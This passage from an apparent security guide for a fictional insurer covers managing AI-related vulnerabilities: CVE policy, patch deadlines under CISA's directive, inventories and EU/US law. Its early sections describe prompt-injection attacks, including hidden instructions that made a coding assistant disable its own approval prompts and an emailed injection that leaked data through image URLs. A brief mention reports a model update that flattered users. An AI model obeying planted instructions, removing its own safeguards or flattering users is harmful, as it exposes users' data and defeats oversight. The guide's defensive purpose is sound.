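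Coding assistants also read text from strangers, such as other people's code and bug reports, and they can change files. In June 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger reported to Microsoft that hidden instructions could make GitHub Copilot add a line to a project's settings file that stopped it asking for approval before running commands. Copilot could then run the attacker's commands on the developer's machine. Microsoft recorded the flaw as CVE-2025-53773 and released a fix on 12 August, about six weeks after the report.

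The attacker first removed the safeguard and then did the damage, as in the one-click attack on OpenClaw. A developer who relied on the approval requests would have seen none. Pellworth can test in a few minutes, on a spare machine, whether any coding assistant can write to the file that holds its own permissions.

### When prompt injection gets a CVE

The Copilot flaw began with a prompt injection, but it fits the CVE system easily because people could name the product, describe what an attacker gained and release a corrected version. EchoLeak, the attack demonstrated against Microsoft 365 Copilot, fits less easily because customers had no software to update.

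The attack needed no click from the victim:

1. The attacker sent an email with instructions worded as if for the human reader, which Microsoft's filter did not recognise as an injection.
2. Later, the victim asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, and Copilot retrieved the email along with other documents.
3. The model followed the instructions and put confidential text into the web address of an image.
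4. The victim's browser fetched the image automatically, by way of a Microsoft service that the page was allowed to contact, and so delivered the text to the attacker.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and published it in June 2025 as CVE-2025-32711. It told customers that they did not need to do anything and that it knew of no victims. The identifier was still useful because a security manager could ask about that specific flaw and find out when the fix took effect and whether the company's logs covered the months before it.

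Langflow had a similar flaw before version 1.9.0. Its Agentic Assistant writes Python code on request, and Langflow ran that code on the server while checking it. Averlon's *CVE-2026-33873* explains that anyone who could reach the assistant and influence the model's output might run commands that way. The CVE covers the running of the code, not the model's writing of it. A model that produced harmful code less often would only have made the attack less reliable.

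Other reports of prompt injection get no CVE. In September 2025 the security company FireTail showed that Google's Gemini would obey instructions written in invisible characters, for example in a calendar invitation. Google treated this as social engineering and declined to change anything. FireTail found that some rival assistants removed the characters first, which suggests that a fix was feasible and that the disagreement was over who was responsible for it.

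Jailbreaks, in which users prompt a chatbot to break its rules, rarely receive a CVE either. A customer who gets Pellworth's chatbot to write a rude poem has embarrassed Pellworth but has not reached any restricted data. If the same trick makes the chatbot reveal another customer's claim, that is a security flaw, but it probably lies in Pellworth's own design, and no public CVE will describe it.

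### Whether CVE suits model behaviour

The CVE Program's rules define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This definition does not exclude models. The rules also allow CVEs for services that only the supplier runs, and provide a tag to mark them. But the numbering authority for the product usually makes the first decision on whether to assign a CVE, and for a large supplier that authority is the supplier itself. So under the same rules, Microsoft could assign a CVE to EchoLeak and Google could decide that invisible characters did not warrant one.

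Those who want more CVEs for model behaviour argue that customers can't manage a risk without a name for it. There is some precedent, since the advisories that Shifat and colleagues classified include prompt injection flaws that some maintainers published through the usual channels.

OpenAI took the opposite view when it opened its bug bounty in 2023. It excluded jailbreaks and similar problems, arguing that they are not separate bugs that a developer can fix one by one. This objection is serious because jailbreaks don't fit the CVE system well. Owners can check a CVE record to see which versions are affected and which are safe, whereas a jailbreak may work on three attempts in ten, survive the next update in slightly different wording, and affect several companies' models at once. Assigning a CVE number to each wording would create more records than security teams could handle, and a single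 record for "prompt injection" could never be closed.

Google's bug bounty for AI products, launched in October 2025, pays for attacks that make a product leak data or take actions the user did not authorise, and directs reports of jailbreaks to the ordinary feedback form. Pellworth could use a similar division. A problem belongs in the CVE system if an outsider crosses a boundary and an engineer can close the gap without retraining the model. Problems that don't meet both conditions need another kind of record.

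One candidate is the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public collection of failures in AI systems. So far it adds little for flaws that already have a CVE. Its entry for CVE-2025-3248, for example, repeats the CVE description almost word for word. AVID would be more useful for failures excluded from the CVE system, if suppliers reported them.

EchoLeak also shows that CVSS is a poor fit for AI assistants. Microsoft scored it 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. They disagreed mainly about whether the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component, which is hard to settle for an assistant that reads a person's email, files and chats. Neither score measures how often the model follows an attacker's instructions.

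OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has drafted a scoring system for agents. Version 0.5 gives an agent up to one point for each of ten features, such as acting without supervision, using tools and remembering past conversations. It then combines the total with the CVSS score:

score = (CVSS + agent points) / 2 × threat multiplier

The multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw and slightly lower if they are not. Suppose attackers are exploiting two flaws. One has a CVSS score of 9.8 and affects a simple chatbot with 2 agent points, so it scores 5.9. The other has a CVSS score of 5.0 and affects a highly independent agent with 9 points, so it scores 7.0.

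A team that patched in that order would fix the 9.8 flaw second, even though a stranger might be able to use it to take over the chatbot's server. Because the formula takes an average, a low agent total can lower the score of a flaw unrelated to the agent's behaviour. The formula also needs a CVSS score, which most jailbreaks lack. The ten features are a good checklist for deciding which of Pellworth's agents to test first, but the resulting score should not replace CVSS for ordinary software flaws.

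### Tracking weaknesses that have no CVE

Suppose a tester at Pellworth finds that text hidden in a claim form makes the agent change a customer's postal address. No scanner will report this, and the model's provider may change the behaviour next week without knowing that it matters to Pellworth. So the team needs its own register of weaknesses, each with an identifier and enough detail for someone else to repeat the test.

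| What to record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Pellworth's identifier | PW-014 |
| Weakness | Hidden text in a claim form changes a postal address |
| Exact model version | The dated name that the provider returns with each answer |
| Pellworth's own settings | Standing instructions, version 12; list of tools, version 5 |
| Test result | 3 changes in 300 runs |
| Control that limits the harm | Letter to the old address before any payment |
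| Supplier's position | Reported on 3 November; no fix promised |
| Next test | After any change of model, instructions or tools |

The model version is the easiest entry to get wrong. Providers often offer both a general name that always leads to the newest version and dated names that stay with one version, so an application that uses the general name can change overnight. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree too readily. A company that tested only once a month could have missed both changes.

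Pellworth should use dated names for the agent and test a new version before moving to it. Providers eventually retire old versions, so somebody should read the retirement notices and book time for testing before the deadline. Even under a dated name, the provider can still alter the filters around the model or the software that runs it. The register should include release notes, status reports and any reply from the provider's security team, with dates, so that Pellworth's team can compare them with a sudden change in its own results.

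Repeating the same test on a schedule can reveal changes that nobody announced. Suppose the claim form succeeds in 3 of 300 runs in November and in 12 of 300 in December. If nothing had changed, each of those 15 successes would be about equally likely to fall in either month. The probability of finding 12 or more in December is then the same as that of at least 12 heads in 15 tosses of a coin:

(455 + 105 + 15 + 1) / 32,768 ≈ 1.8%

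That is low enough to justify an investigation, but not an accusation against the provider. A team that runs such a test every week and reacts at about this level should expect roughly one false alarm a year. The team should first run another 300 and check whether Pellworth's developers changed the instructions or the tools. If the higher rate persists and nothing at Pellworth has changed, the team should send the provider the test and both sets of results, and limit what the agent can change until the provider answers.

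## Finding affected systems and deciding what to patch first

Pellworth's register covers weaknesses that its own testers find. For a published flaw, the team starts from an advisory that names a program and the affected versions. The team then has to work out whether Pellworth runs that program, where, and who is allowed to change it. It can find this out in minutes from a good inventory, but without one it may still be asking around when a three-day deadline passes.

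### What to put in the inventory

| Item | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version; hash (a fingerprint of the file); source; file format; whether it comes with code | Did we load the malicious model in this report? |
| Model server | Program and version; operating system; container image; optional features in use; who can reach it | Does this flaw affect our set-up? |
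| Gateway | Version; connected models and tools; who has administrator rights | What could an intruder reach from here? |
| Agent | Model; version of its instructions; tools and permissions; whose text it reads | What could a hidden instruction make it do? |
| Key | What it opens; where the copies are; who can replace it; when it expires | What do we replace after a break-in? |

Each entry also needs an owner and the date when somebody last checked it.

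Much of the software detail can come from a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of a program's components and their versions. A good one includes indirect dependencies, which are the components that other components rely on. An AI bill of materials adds the models, the add-ons that modify them and the datasets used in training. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can describe both software and models. Build tools can generate most of the software list, but somebody usually has to trace a model's origin by hand.

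A bill of materials lists a system's components but not their settings. It can show that a server runs Langflow 1.12.8, but not whether automatic login is on. It also doesn't show whether Python runs in the optimised mode that disabled one of vLLM's security checks. Pellworth has to record such settings separately, because whether an attack works often depends on them.

### How copies go missing

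AI software is easy to install and often contains copies of other software, so the first inventory will be incomplete. A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run, so ten images may hold ten copies of one library, each needing its own update. Data scientists can install a library from inside a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, without the copy appearing on a central list. The OpenCV package that vLLM uses for videos contains its own FFmpeg decoder, so a search for packages called FFmpeg may miss it. Staff also install tools themselves, like the analyst who started a Langflow server for a demonstration and forgot about it.

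Each kind of copy needs a different search. An image scanner opens containers and lists what is inside, and some scanners can do the same for notebook environments. For a bundled decoder, the team has to check which version the library's developers built in. A network scan can find forgotten servers by their default ports, which are 7860 for Langflow, 4000 for LiteLLM and 8000 for vLLM, although many unrelated programs also use port 8000. Cloud bills and expense claims can reveal AI services that network scans miss.

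A scanner's own coverage figure is little help in finding missed systems, because it counts only the machines on the scanner's list. ComplianceHub gives the example of a tool that reports 100% coverage of 4,000 listed machines on a network with 5,200 live addresses.

Comparing two separate searches gives a better idea of how many AI services both have missed. Suppose the inventory lists 40 services, a network scan finds 30, and 24 appear in both. The scan found 24 of the 40 listed services, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the services at Pellworth, there are 30 / 0.6 = 50 in total. The two searches together found 46 different services (40 + 30 − 24), so about four are still missing. This estimate assumes that the scan finds unlisted services as easily as listed ones, but both searches tend to miss a server on an analyst's laptop, so the true number is probably higher.

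### Starlette, a hidden dependency

Few companies deliberately install Starlette, the web library that vLLM, LiteLLM and Langflow use. It comes with FastAPI, which many AI programs use to build web services. In May 2026, Techzine reported a flaw in Starlette, CVE-2026-48710, which researchers had named BadHost. CISA listed it more than three months later.

The flaw is in how Starlette handled the Host header, the part of a web request that names the site the sender wants. Starlette used this header to rebuild the full web address of each request, and a malformed header could change the path in the rebuilt address. Corgea explains that Starlette still delivered the request to its real destination. But developers often wrote login checks that read the rebuilt address. If that path needed no login, the check let the request through to a page that did.

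Version 1.0.1 fixes the flaw, and a proxy in front of the server can block the attack by rejecting malformed headers. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48710* rates the impact as moderate. According to Penligent, GitHub's advisory gives the flaw a CVSS score of 6.5. Forkast reports that the LiteLLM flaw CISA listed on the same day scores 8.8. CISA still gave federal agencies the same 14 days to fix both.

Finding every copy of Starlette is harder than installing the fix. NVD's *CVE-2026-48710* (2026) names several container images in Red Hat OpenShift AI, a platform for building and running models. Upgrading Starlette on the host machine does not change the copy inside an image, so the owner has to install a rebuilt image.

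vLLM's login bypass also involved Starlette, but it has its own identifier, CVE-2026-48746, as Hanwate (2026) records in Red Hat's bug tracker. A search for BadHost's CVE would not find it.

A team that upgraded to Starlette 1.0.1 soon had another flaw to check. MITRE's *CVE-2026-48818* (2026) describes a problem with how Starlette serves files. Version 1.1.0 fixes the problem, which doesn't affect POSIX systems such as Linux and macOS. If the inventory records operating systems, Pellworth can rule out its Linux servers at once and look for Windows laptops.

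### The four questions in CISA's directive

On 10 June 2026 CISA issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which sets deadlines for US federal agencies to fix published flaws. It replaced two older directives, including one that gave agencies two weeks for most recent flaws in the KEV catalogue, whatever system they affected. The new deadline depends on four questions:

- **Is the system exposed?** Yes, if strangers can reach it over a public network, wherever the machine is.
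- **Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?**
- **Can attackers automate the attack?** Yes, if a program can reliably do everything from finding targets to exploiting them.
- **Would an attacker gain partial or total control?** Control is total if the attacker can make the software do anything, or if the attack reliably reveals login credentials. A crash counts as partial control.

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions with the CVE record, but only the owner can answer the question about exposure. For the second Starlette flaw, CISA found no exploitation, judged that attackers could automate the attack, and rated the impact as partial.

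The deadlines below come from CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, a guide to a tool for applying the directive. CERT/CC is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws.

| | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
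| Not in KEV, not exposed | Next upgrade | Next upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| Not in KEV, exposed | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| In KEV, not exposed | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| In KEV, exposed | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |

"Next upgrade" means the fix can wait until the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. Forensic triage is a check for signs that an attacker has already broken in.

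Anyone writing a patching policy should copy this table rather than a summary of it, because some summaries are wrong. Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026) says that every flaw in the KEV catalogue that gives total control requires triage and a fix within three days. But the deadline is 14 days if the system isn't exposed and attackers can't automate the attack. Cybersecurity Dive says the three-day deadline is for flaws that attackers already exploit. That deadline also applies to an automatable flaw that gives total control of an exposed system, even if nobody is known to have used it.

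According to the directive's text, which Red Sky Alliance reproduces, deadlines are counted in calendar days. The count starts when CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue or when the agency finds it on a system and reports it on its dashboard, whichever comes first. Taking a system off the internet usually gives the agency more time, but the deadline gets shorter again if CISA later adds the flaw to the catalogue. For a listed flaw that attackers can exploit automatically to gain total control, taking the system off the internet does not change the deadline.

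Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculates that taking a system off the internet can lengthen the deadline for 76.7% of its flaws. According to the table, it lengthens the deadline for every flaw outside the KEV catalogue, or nearly all of them, so Tenable's figure may measure something narrower, such as the share that can then wait for the next upgrade.

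### Who has to follow it

The directive binds civilian federal agencies but doesn't cover national security systems. It applies to contractors only if their contracts require it, although agencies must review those contracts. Pellworth is a private insurer, so it can choose whether to follow the directive. In its announcement, CISA (2026) recommends the approach to any organisation.

Agencies must meet the full timetable from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use, has set the same date for cloud providers to follow its new rules on vulnerabilities. Its notice of 16 June brought that date forward by about six months (FedRAMP, 2026). A provider that isn't ready can keep its certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective plan, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. The rules let providers reduce a risk instead of removing the flaw, for example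 by making the vulnerable part unreachable from the internet. They also tell providers to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless there is evidence that they can't.

If Pellworth uses a FedRAMP-certified service, it can ask how the provider meets these rules. The answer may not cover the version Pellworth buys, because some providers run a separate version for government customers.

For AI systems, Pellworth should answer the exposure question with "exposed" whenever a stranger's file, email or web page can reach the vulnerable code, even if the machine has no public address. The one-click attack on OpenClaw, for example, worked through the victim's own browser, so even an installation that was closed to the network was exposed. With CISA's other answers for that flaw (not automatable, total control) and no KEV entry, answering "exposed" gives a deadline of 14 days, while answering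 "not exposed" would have let the fix wait for the next upgrade.

### Five flaws in three different orders

Suppose Pellworth finds five published flaws in its systems on the same morning. The flaws and their scores are invented but resemble real ones. The EPSS scores are the kind that FIRST, an association of incident response teams, publishes every day.

| System | What the flaw allows | CVSS | EPSS | In KEV | Exposed | Automatable | Control |
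|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video test server | A crafted video runs commands; staff load only their own files | 9.8 | 4% | No | No | Yes | Total |
| Langflow demonstration server | A logged-in user runs commands | 8.8 | 35% | No | Yes | Yes | Total |
| Chatbot's model server | A malicious model runs its own code when somebody loads it | 8.8 | 0.5% | No | No | No | Total |
| Document store | An employee reads and edits other teams' papers | 7.1 | 50% | Yes | No | No | Partial |
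| Gateway | A stranger reads and alters some log entries | 6.5 | 12% | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partial |

The three methods put them in very different orders:

| System | Place by CVSS | Place by EPSS | Place by the directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video test server | 1 | 4 | 4 (60 days) |
| Langflow demonstration server | Joint 2 | 2 | Joint 1 (3 days) |
| Chatbot's model server | Joint 2 | 5 | 5 (next upgrade) |
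| Document store | 4 | 1 | 3 (14 days) |
| Gateway | 5 | 3 | Joint 1 (3 days) |

CVSS gives the Langflow server and the chatbot's model server the same score because an attacker could do about the same damage to either. But anyone on the internet can reach the Langflow server, while the attack on the model server works only if a staff member loads a malicious model. The directive therefore allows three days to patch the Langflow server and longer for the model server.

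CISA might answer "no" to the automation question for the Langflow flaw, because the attack requires a login. This server has automatic login enabled, so Pellworth should change the answer to "yes", which shortens the deadline from 14 days to three.

EPSS ranks the document store first. Attackers are probably exploiting the same product at companies that have put it on the internet, which Pellworth has not done. EPSS estimates the chance of exploitation anywhere in the world and does not account for a company's own network.

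The gateway's flaw ranks last by CVSS, although attackers are already exploiting it on publicly reachable systems. CISA's patching deadlines don't always follow CVSS scores either. Trent (2026) reports in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that on 20 November CISA added four flaws to the KEV catalogue and gave agencies three days to fix all of them, although three had CVSS scores of 9.8 and the fourth, in an SAP product, scored 6.5.

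Pellworth should use the directive's order, with two changes. The KEV catalogue is incomplete, so good evidence of exploitation from another source should count as a "yes". *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks using 61 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and that CISA had listed only 12 of them. If VulnCheck lists the Langflow flaw, Pellworth should also check that server for intruders.

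The other change is to consider how much a break-in would harm the business. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) recommends this, but the directive's four questions leave it out. An agent that can redirect claim payments deserves attention before a public page of office opening times, even if the answers to the four questions are the same for both. The effort each fix takes matters too. Nobody needs the Langflow demonstration, so the team can switch it off in five minutes and spend the rest of the morning on the gateway.

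### The chance that attackers use at least one

EPSS scores are probabilities, so the team can combine them. If p is the score for each flaw, the chance that attackers exploit at least one of the five somewhere in the next 30 days is 1 minus the product of the (1 − p) terms:

1 − (0.96 × 0.65 × 0.995 × 0.50 × 0.88) = 1 − 0.273 ≈ 73%

This assumes that attacks on one product don't make attacks on the others more or less likely. That is doubtful, because someone who scans the internet for AI servers may try several flaws in the same week. If the flaws tend to be exploited together, the chance that at least one is exploited is lower than 73%, but it can't fall below 50%, the highest single score. If attackers instead concentrate on one product at a time, the chance could be close to 100%.

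The same formula shows how small risks accumulate. Under the same assumption, a company with 100 flaws that each score 1% faces a 63% chance that attackers will use at least one that month.

Using this number to choose what to fix would be a mistake. Fixing the document store and the Langflow server, the first two in the EPSS order, cuts the number from 73% to 16%. Fixing the Langflow server and the gateway, as the directive requires, only cuts it to 52%. But most of that 52% comes from the chance of attacks on other companies' document stores, and following the directive fixes the two systems at Pellworth that strangers can reach.

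### Patching a model server

Suppose CISA adds a vLLM flaw to the KEV catalogue. Attackers can automate it to run commands, and all four of Pellworth's model servers have it. The deadline is three days, with triage. CISA published guidance for this case alongside the directive, and Inside Privacy gives its timings:

| Time after CISA lists the flaw | What the guidance recommends |
|---|---|
| Within 2 hours | Decide whether the three-day deadline applies; call in the response team; set up a way to talk that doesn't rely on the affected systems |
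| 2 to 24 hours | Save evidence that would disappear when the machine is switched off, then install the patch |
| 6 to 24 hours | Start to contain the affected systems |
| 24 to 48 hours | Search the evidence for signs of an intruder |
| 48 to 72 hours | Write a report and decide whether to escalate |

Before patching, the team should save the server's memory, the list of running programs and the open network connections, and copy the logs to another machine. Installing a new version restarts the server, which clears its memory. The team can then spend an hour searching for programs the server had no reason to start, new scheduled tasks and connections to unfamiliar addresses. If it finds any, it should rebuild the server from a clean image rather than just patch it, because an intruder may have left another way in.

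**Restricting access.** Pellworth should restrict access to the servers at the start, sooner than CISA's guidance suggests. A firewall rule that lets only the gateway reach the servers, and stops the servers from contacting the internet, doesn't erase anything in memory. CISA warns that containing a system too early can alert an intruder. That matters for an agency with analysts who can watch the intruder's next move, but Pellworth's three-person team gains more from blocking the intruder's access. If customers' requests can still trigger the flaw through the gateway, the team should also switch off the affected feature or take the chatbot offline.

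**Testing the model.** The same model can answer differently after a vLLM upgrade, because the new version may format prompts differently, change a default setting or round numbers in another way. Before the upgrade, the team should save the old version's answers to a fixed set of real questions, with customers' names removed. It should then ask the new version the same questions on a spare machine and check for wrong policy terms, broken formatting, unexpected refusals and slow replies. As with the hostile emails, 299 questions without a serious error rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. If the model also serves the agent, the team should send the hostile emails again, because a change in how vLLM marks the parts of a prompt could make hidden instructions more effective.

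A three-day deadline leaves time for one night of such tests, but not for a month of trials. If a small fault remains, Pellworth should usually install the patch anyway and warn the staff who handle complaints, because a chatbot that formats its lists badly for a week does less harm than an intruder on the model servers.

The team upgrades the four servers in stages. It starts with one, and the gateway sends that server a small share of the questions. After an hour without problems, the team upgrades a second server, then the others. It should keep the old image in case the new version fails under load, but reverting to it brings back the flaw, so the access restrictions stay in place until all four servers run the new version.

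The team should replace every key stored on the servers, but only once the clean version is running, because an intruder on an old server could steal the new keys too. If the logs show that a stranger has already used a key, the team should cancel it immediately, even if that stops the chatbot.

**Confirming the fix.** A new file on disk doesn't confirm the fix, because the old program may still be running in memory. The team should query each running server for its version, repeat the scan that found the flaw and, if a harmless test request exists, check that the server rejects it. It should also correct the template that Pellworth's cloud account uses to start extra servers at busy times. Otherwise a fifth server could start the following Monday from the old image. For a hidden component such as Starlette, the team has to check inside the running container.

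### When no patch exists

Some flaws, such as Langflow's CVE-2026-0768, have no confirmed fix. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from a law firm, notes that CISA's guidance doesn't cover flaws without a patch, and that agencies should contact CISA in hard cases. The directive itself accepts ways to remove a flaw other than patching, including taking the system out of service.

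The best first step is to take the system off the internet. In the worked example, this would extend the Langflow server's deadline from three days to 60, though it would return to three days, with triage, if CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue. After that, the team can switch off the vulnerable feature, or block its address at a proxy and require a separate login there. It can also give the server narrower credentials, so a break-in would expose less. A filter for known attack text is the weakest of these measures.

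The team should try to reach the blocked feature from outside Pellworth's network, because a rule in a settings file may not work. Whoever decides to keep the system running should then write down the reason and a date for reviewing the decision. If the supplier still offers no fix by that date, Pellworth should plan to replace the product.

### Whether anyone can keep up

Far more flaws are being published than a year ago. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) gives two counts for the year so far: 100,222 by VulnCheck on 13 November and 97,664 by the tracking site CVE.ICU the next morning. CVE.ICU counted 48,150 in all of 2025. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000*, published in June, reported a forecast that both 2026 counts far exceed. A VulnCheck researcher whom KIberblick quotes attributes most of the flood to people who use AI to search for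 flaws.

Attackers exploit few of these flaws. Garrity counted 495 that became known to be exploited in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that time. Flaws found with AI were exploited at a similar rate (14 of 1,061, or 1.3%). Only 28 of the 495 were in AI products. These shares may rise, because evidence of exploitation often appears months after a flaw becomes public.

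The directive is meant to make this work manageable. When CISA tried the method at one large agency, only 1% of the findings needed a fix within three days and more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade, according to Tenable. If Pellworth had 2,000 findings in the same proportions, it would have to fix 20 within three days. However, one agency is weak evidence, and an insurer with more systems on the internet would have more urgent work.

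Organisations have been much slower than these deadlines require. Tenable cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fix a flaw completely was 43 days.

The damage from that delay depends on how soon attackers exploit a flaw. Garrity found evidence that 23% of the exploited flaws were exploited on or before the day the CVE appeared. No patching deadline helps with those, so organisations have to rely on access restrictions and good logs. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws, some 40% of the half-year's total, within 31 days of publication. An organisation that needs 43 days would therefore be too late for roughly two in five of the flaws that attackers use.

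It is less clear that attackers are getting faster. Garrity's median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but the number of flaws exploited within 31 days hardly changed. Google researchers counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited between January and August, against 127 in all of 2025, and think attackers now turn published patches into attacks more quickly (reported in Greig, 2026). Google's totals are much smaller than VulnCheck's, so the two evidently count different things. Both sets of figures support fixing a small number of flaws very quickly.

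The data needed to choose those flaws has become less complete. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and product names to CVE records, and many scanners use those names to match flaws to software. NIST, which runs the database, announced in April 2026 that it would no longer try to analyse every CVE. The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST marks the CVEs it sets aside as "Not Scheduled", including the backlog from before March, and no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the body that issued the CVE has given one. Users can request an analysis by email.

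*Two Months In* (2026) measured the effect and found that NIST had not scheduled analysis for 5,099 (38%) of the 13,441 CVEs published between 15 April and 15 June. NVD's *CVE-2026-48818* (2026) shows that NIST took nine days to analyse the second Starlette flaw, while CISA published its answers on the first day. NIST has since asked outside experts to suggest by 13 October how AI could help repair the database, according to todb's *Simmering in the hot alphabet soup of vuln management* (2026). Mascellino's *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (2026) reports that CISA also set out a plan for better CVE records in September.

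CISA's own answers are also incomplete. The directive states that CISA publishes them for every CVE, but Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found them for only 45.8%. VulnCheck sells answers for the rest, so it has a reason to draw attention to the gap.

A clean scan at Pellworth may therefore mean only that nobody has linked a flaw to the product's name. The team can reduce this risk by comparing its bills of materials with OSV and GitHub's advisories, which identify software by the package names that developers use. If there is no information on whether attackers can automate exploitation of a flaw, Pellworth should follow FedRAMP and assume they can. For a flaw outside the KEV catalogue in an exposed system, this assumption shortens the deadline from 60 days to 14, or from 14 days to three if the flaw gives attackers total control.

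## Which laws require patching, reporting and testing

CISA's directive is optional for Pellworth, but the company must comply with insurance and personal data laws. A company's duties under these laws depend on where it operates and what it does there. One flaw in a gateway can require the company that wrote the software to notify one authority and the company that runs it to notify three others. We assume from here on that Pellworth holds insurance licences in New York and Ireland and uses one gateway for customers in both.

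Five EU laws matter most. The AI Act regulates AI systems and models. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) regulates makers of software and connected devices. The NIS2 directive covers operators of essential services, such as energy, transport and cloud computing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers and other financial firms. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers anyone who handles personal data.

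In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the largest models. New York's financial cybersecurity rule, Part 500, applies to banks and insurers licensed there. CIRCIA, a federal law, will require critical infrastructure companies to report incidents once CISA's rule is final. Australia's CPS 234, a standard for banks, insurers and pension funds, is a useful comparison because it clearly requires testing.

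| Who | Fix flaws | Report flaws | Report incidents | Test the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of the largest models | AI Act, in general terms | No | AI Act; SB 53; RAISE from January 2027 | No |
| Makers of software products | CRA, from December 2027 | CRA, since September 2026 | CRA, since September 2026 | No |
| Operators of essential services | NIS2 | No | NIS2; CIRCIA once its rule takes effect | Some of them, under NIS2 rules |
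| Banks and insurers | DORA; Part 500 | CPS 234, for serious weaknesses they can't fix soon | DORA; Part 500; CPS 234 | DORA; Part 500; CPS 234 |
| Public bodies | CISA's directive, for US civilian agencies | The directive's dashboard | To CISA in the US; NIS2 in the EU | Federal standards in the US |

### Fixing flaws

CISA's directive is unusual because it sets a deadline in days. Most of the other laws require only that a company fix flaws promptly, and leave the company to decide what "promptly" means and defend its decision later.

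DORA's technical standards are the most specific of these for Pellworth. An insurer must scan the systems behind its critical functions at least once a week and track the open-source libraries in them. It must also set its own patching deadlines and a procedure for missed ones. Pellworth could use CISA's table to set these deadlines, but a supervisor can then hold it to them, so it should commit only to deadlines that a team of three can meet. Part 500 requires automated scans, a yearly penetration test from inside and outside the network, and timely fixes in order of risk.

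NIS2 requires operators to handle vulnerabilities but sets no timetable. More detailed EU rules apply to cloud companies and managed service providers, which must install security patches within a reasonable time, test them first, and record their reasons if they decide not to install one. Pellworth can ask its managed service provider for these records.

The CRA will put more of the work on suppliers. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws. They must fix new flaws without delay and provide free security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. Products must also be secure by default, unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. A commercial product that made every visitor an administrator, as Langflow's automatic login did, would probably break this rule.

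Only the AI Act explicitly mentions attacks on models. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist poisoned training data, poisoned components and inputs designed to make a model produce errors. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but the last category is broad enough to include it. High-risk systems were due to comply by August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed the deadlines, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The new deadlines are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems inside products, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The 2 December 2026 deadlines listed in AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* concern new prohibitions and the marking of synthetic content, not security.

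The stand-alone category includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For insurers, the Act lists only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Pellworth sells home insurance, so the category probably doesn't cover its claims agent, but it would cover a tool that ranks Pellworth's job applicants.

### Reporting flaws

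Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) has required manufacturers to report any flaw that attackers are exploiting in their products on sale in the EU, including products that were already on the market. Before then, a software company that learned of attacks on its product could usually decide whom to tell. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) describes the CRA as the change from voluntary sharing to a legal duty.

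According to ComplexDiscovery, the report goes through one online platform to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA at the same time. cyberresilienceact.eu's *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026) confirms that the platform opened on the day. The manufacturer has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours for a fuller notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available.

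These reports are confidential, so Pellworth shouldn't expect a new public list. A CSIRT normally passes a report on to its counterparts in other countries, but may delay this on security grounds, according to the European Commission. The manufacturer must separately tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do. Pellworth should therefore make sure that each supplier has the address of the inbox that someone checks at weekends.

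The duty applies even if a vulnerability has no CVE. The CRA defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which could include a prompt injection for which a supplier has declined to assign a CVE. How far the duty covers cloud services is less clear. The CRA covers remote processing that a product needs to work, but it may not cover a service that customers use only through a browser.

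The reporting rules also leave a gap for open-source projects. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) includes open-source stewards, the organisations that support such projects without selling them, but ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* adds "once applicable". The article that binds stewards takes effect with the rest of the law in December 2027. Until then, there may be nobody who must report a flaw in a free copy of vLLM, although Red Hat must report the same flaw in the products it sells.

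Pellworth is mainly a user of software and has no duty to report flaws in other people's products. It should check whether the CRA treats it as the manufacturer of any app it gives to customers.

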